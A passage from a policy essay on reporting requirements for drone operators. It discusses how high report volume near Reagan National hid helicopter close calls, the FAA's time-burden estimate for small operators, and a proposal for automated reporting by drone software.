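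Too many reports can also hide the important ones. Controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports about the airspace around Reagan National in 11 years, and only 90, about one in 1,900, described close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes. Nobody could have found the pattern by reading the reports in order. This volume is a good reason to use standard fields that software can search, but a weak reason to collect fewer reports, because those 90 were among the most important.

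The burden on small companies is a more serious concern. The FAA estimates that each monthly report would take 30 to 50 minutes, so a company would spend six to ten hours a year on them. That is trivial for a company with a thousand drones but noticeable for a farmer with one. A requirement to buy a second sensor or pay for radar checks would cost the farmer far more.

Exempting small companies completely would leave a large gap. Five hundred companies that each fly 200 hours a year fly 100,000 hours between them, as much as a fairly large delivery company. Many of those hours would be over farmland, where non-broadcasting aircraft such as crop dusters are most common. It would be better if the drone's software sent the records automatically and the regulator paid for radar checks on a sample of routes. The manufacturer would write the software once for all its customers, and a farmer would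 only have to connect the drone to the internet.
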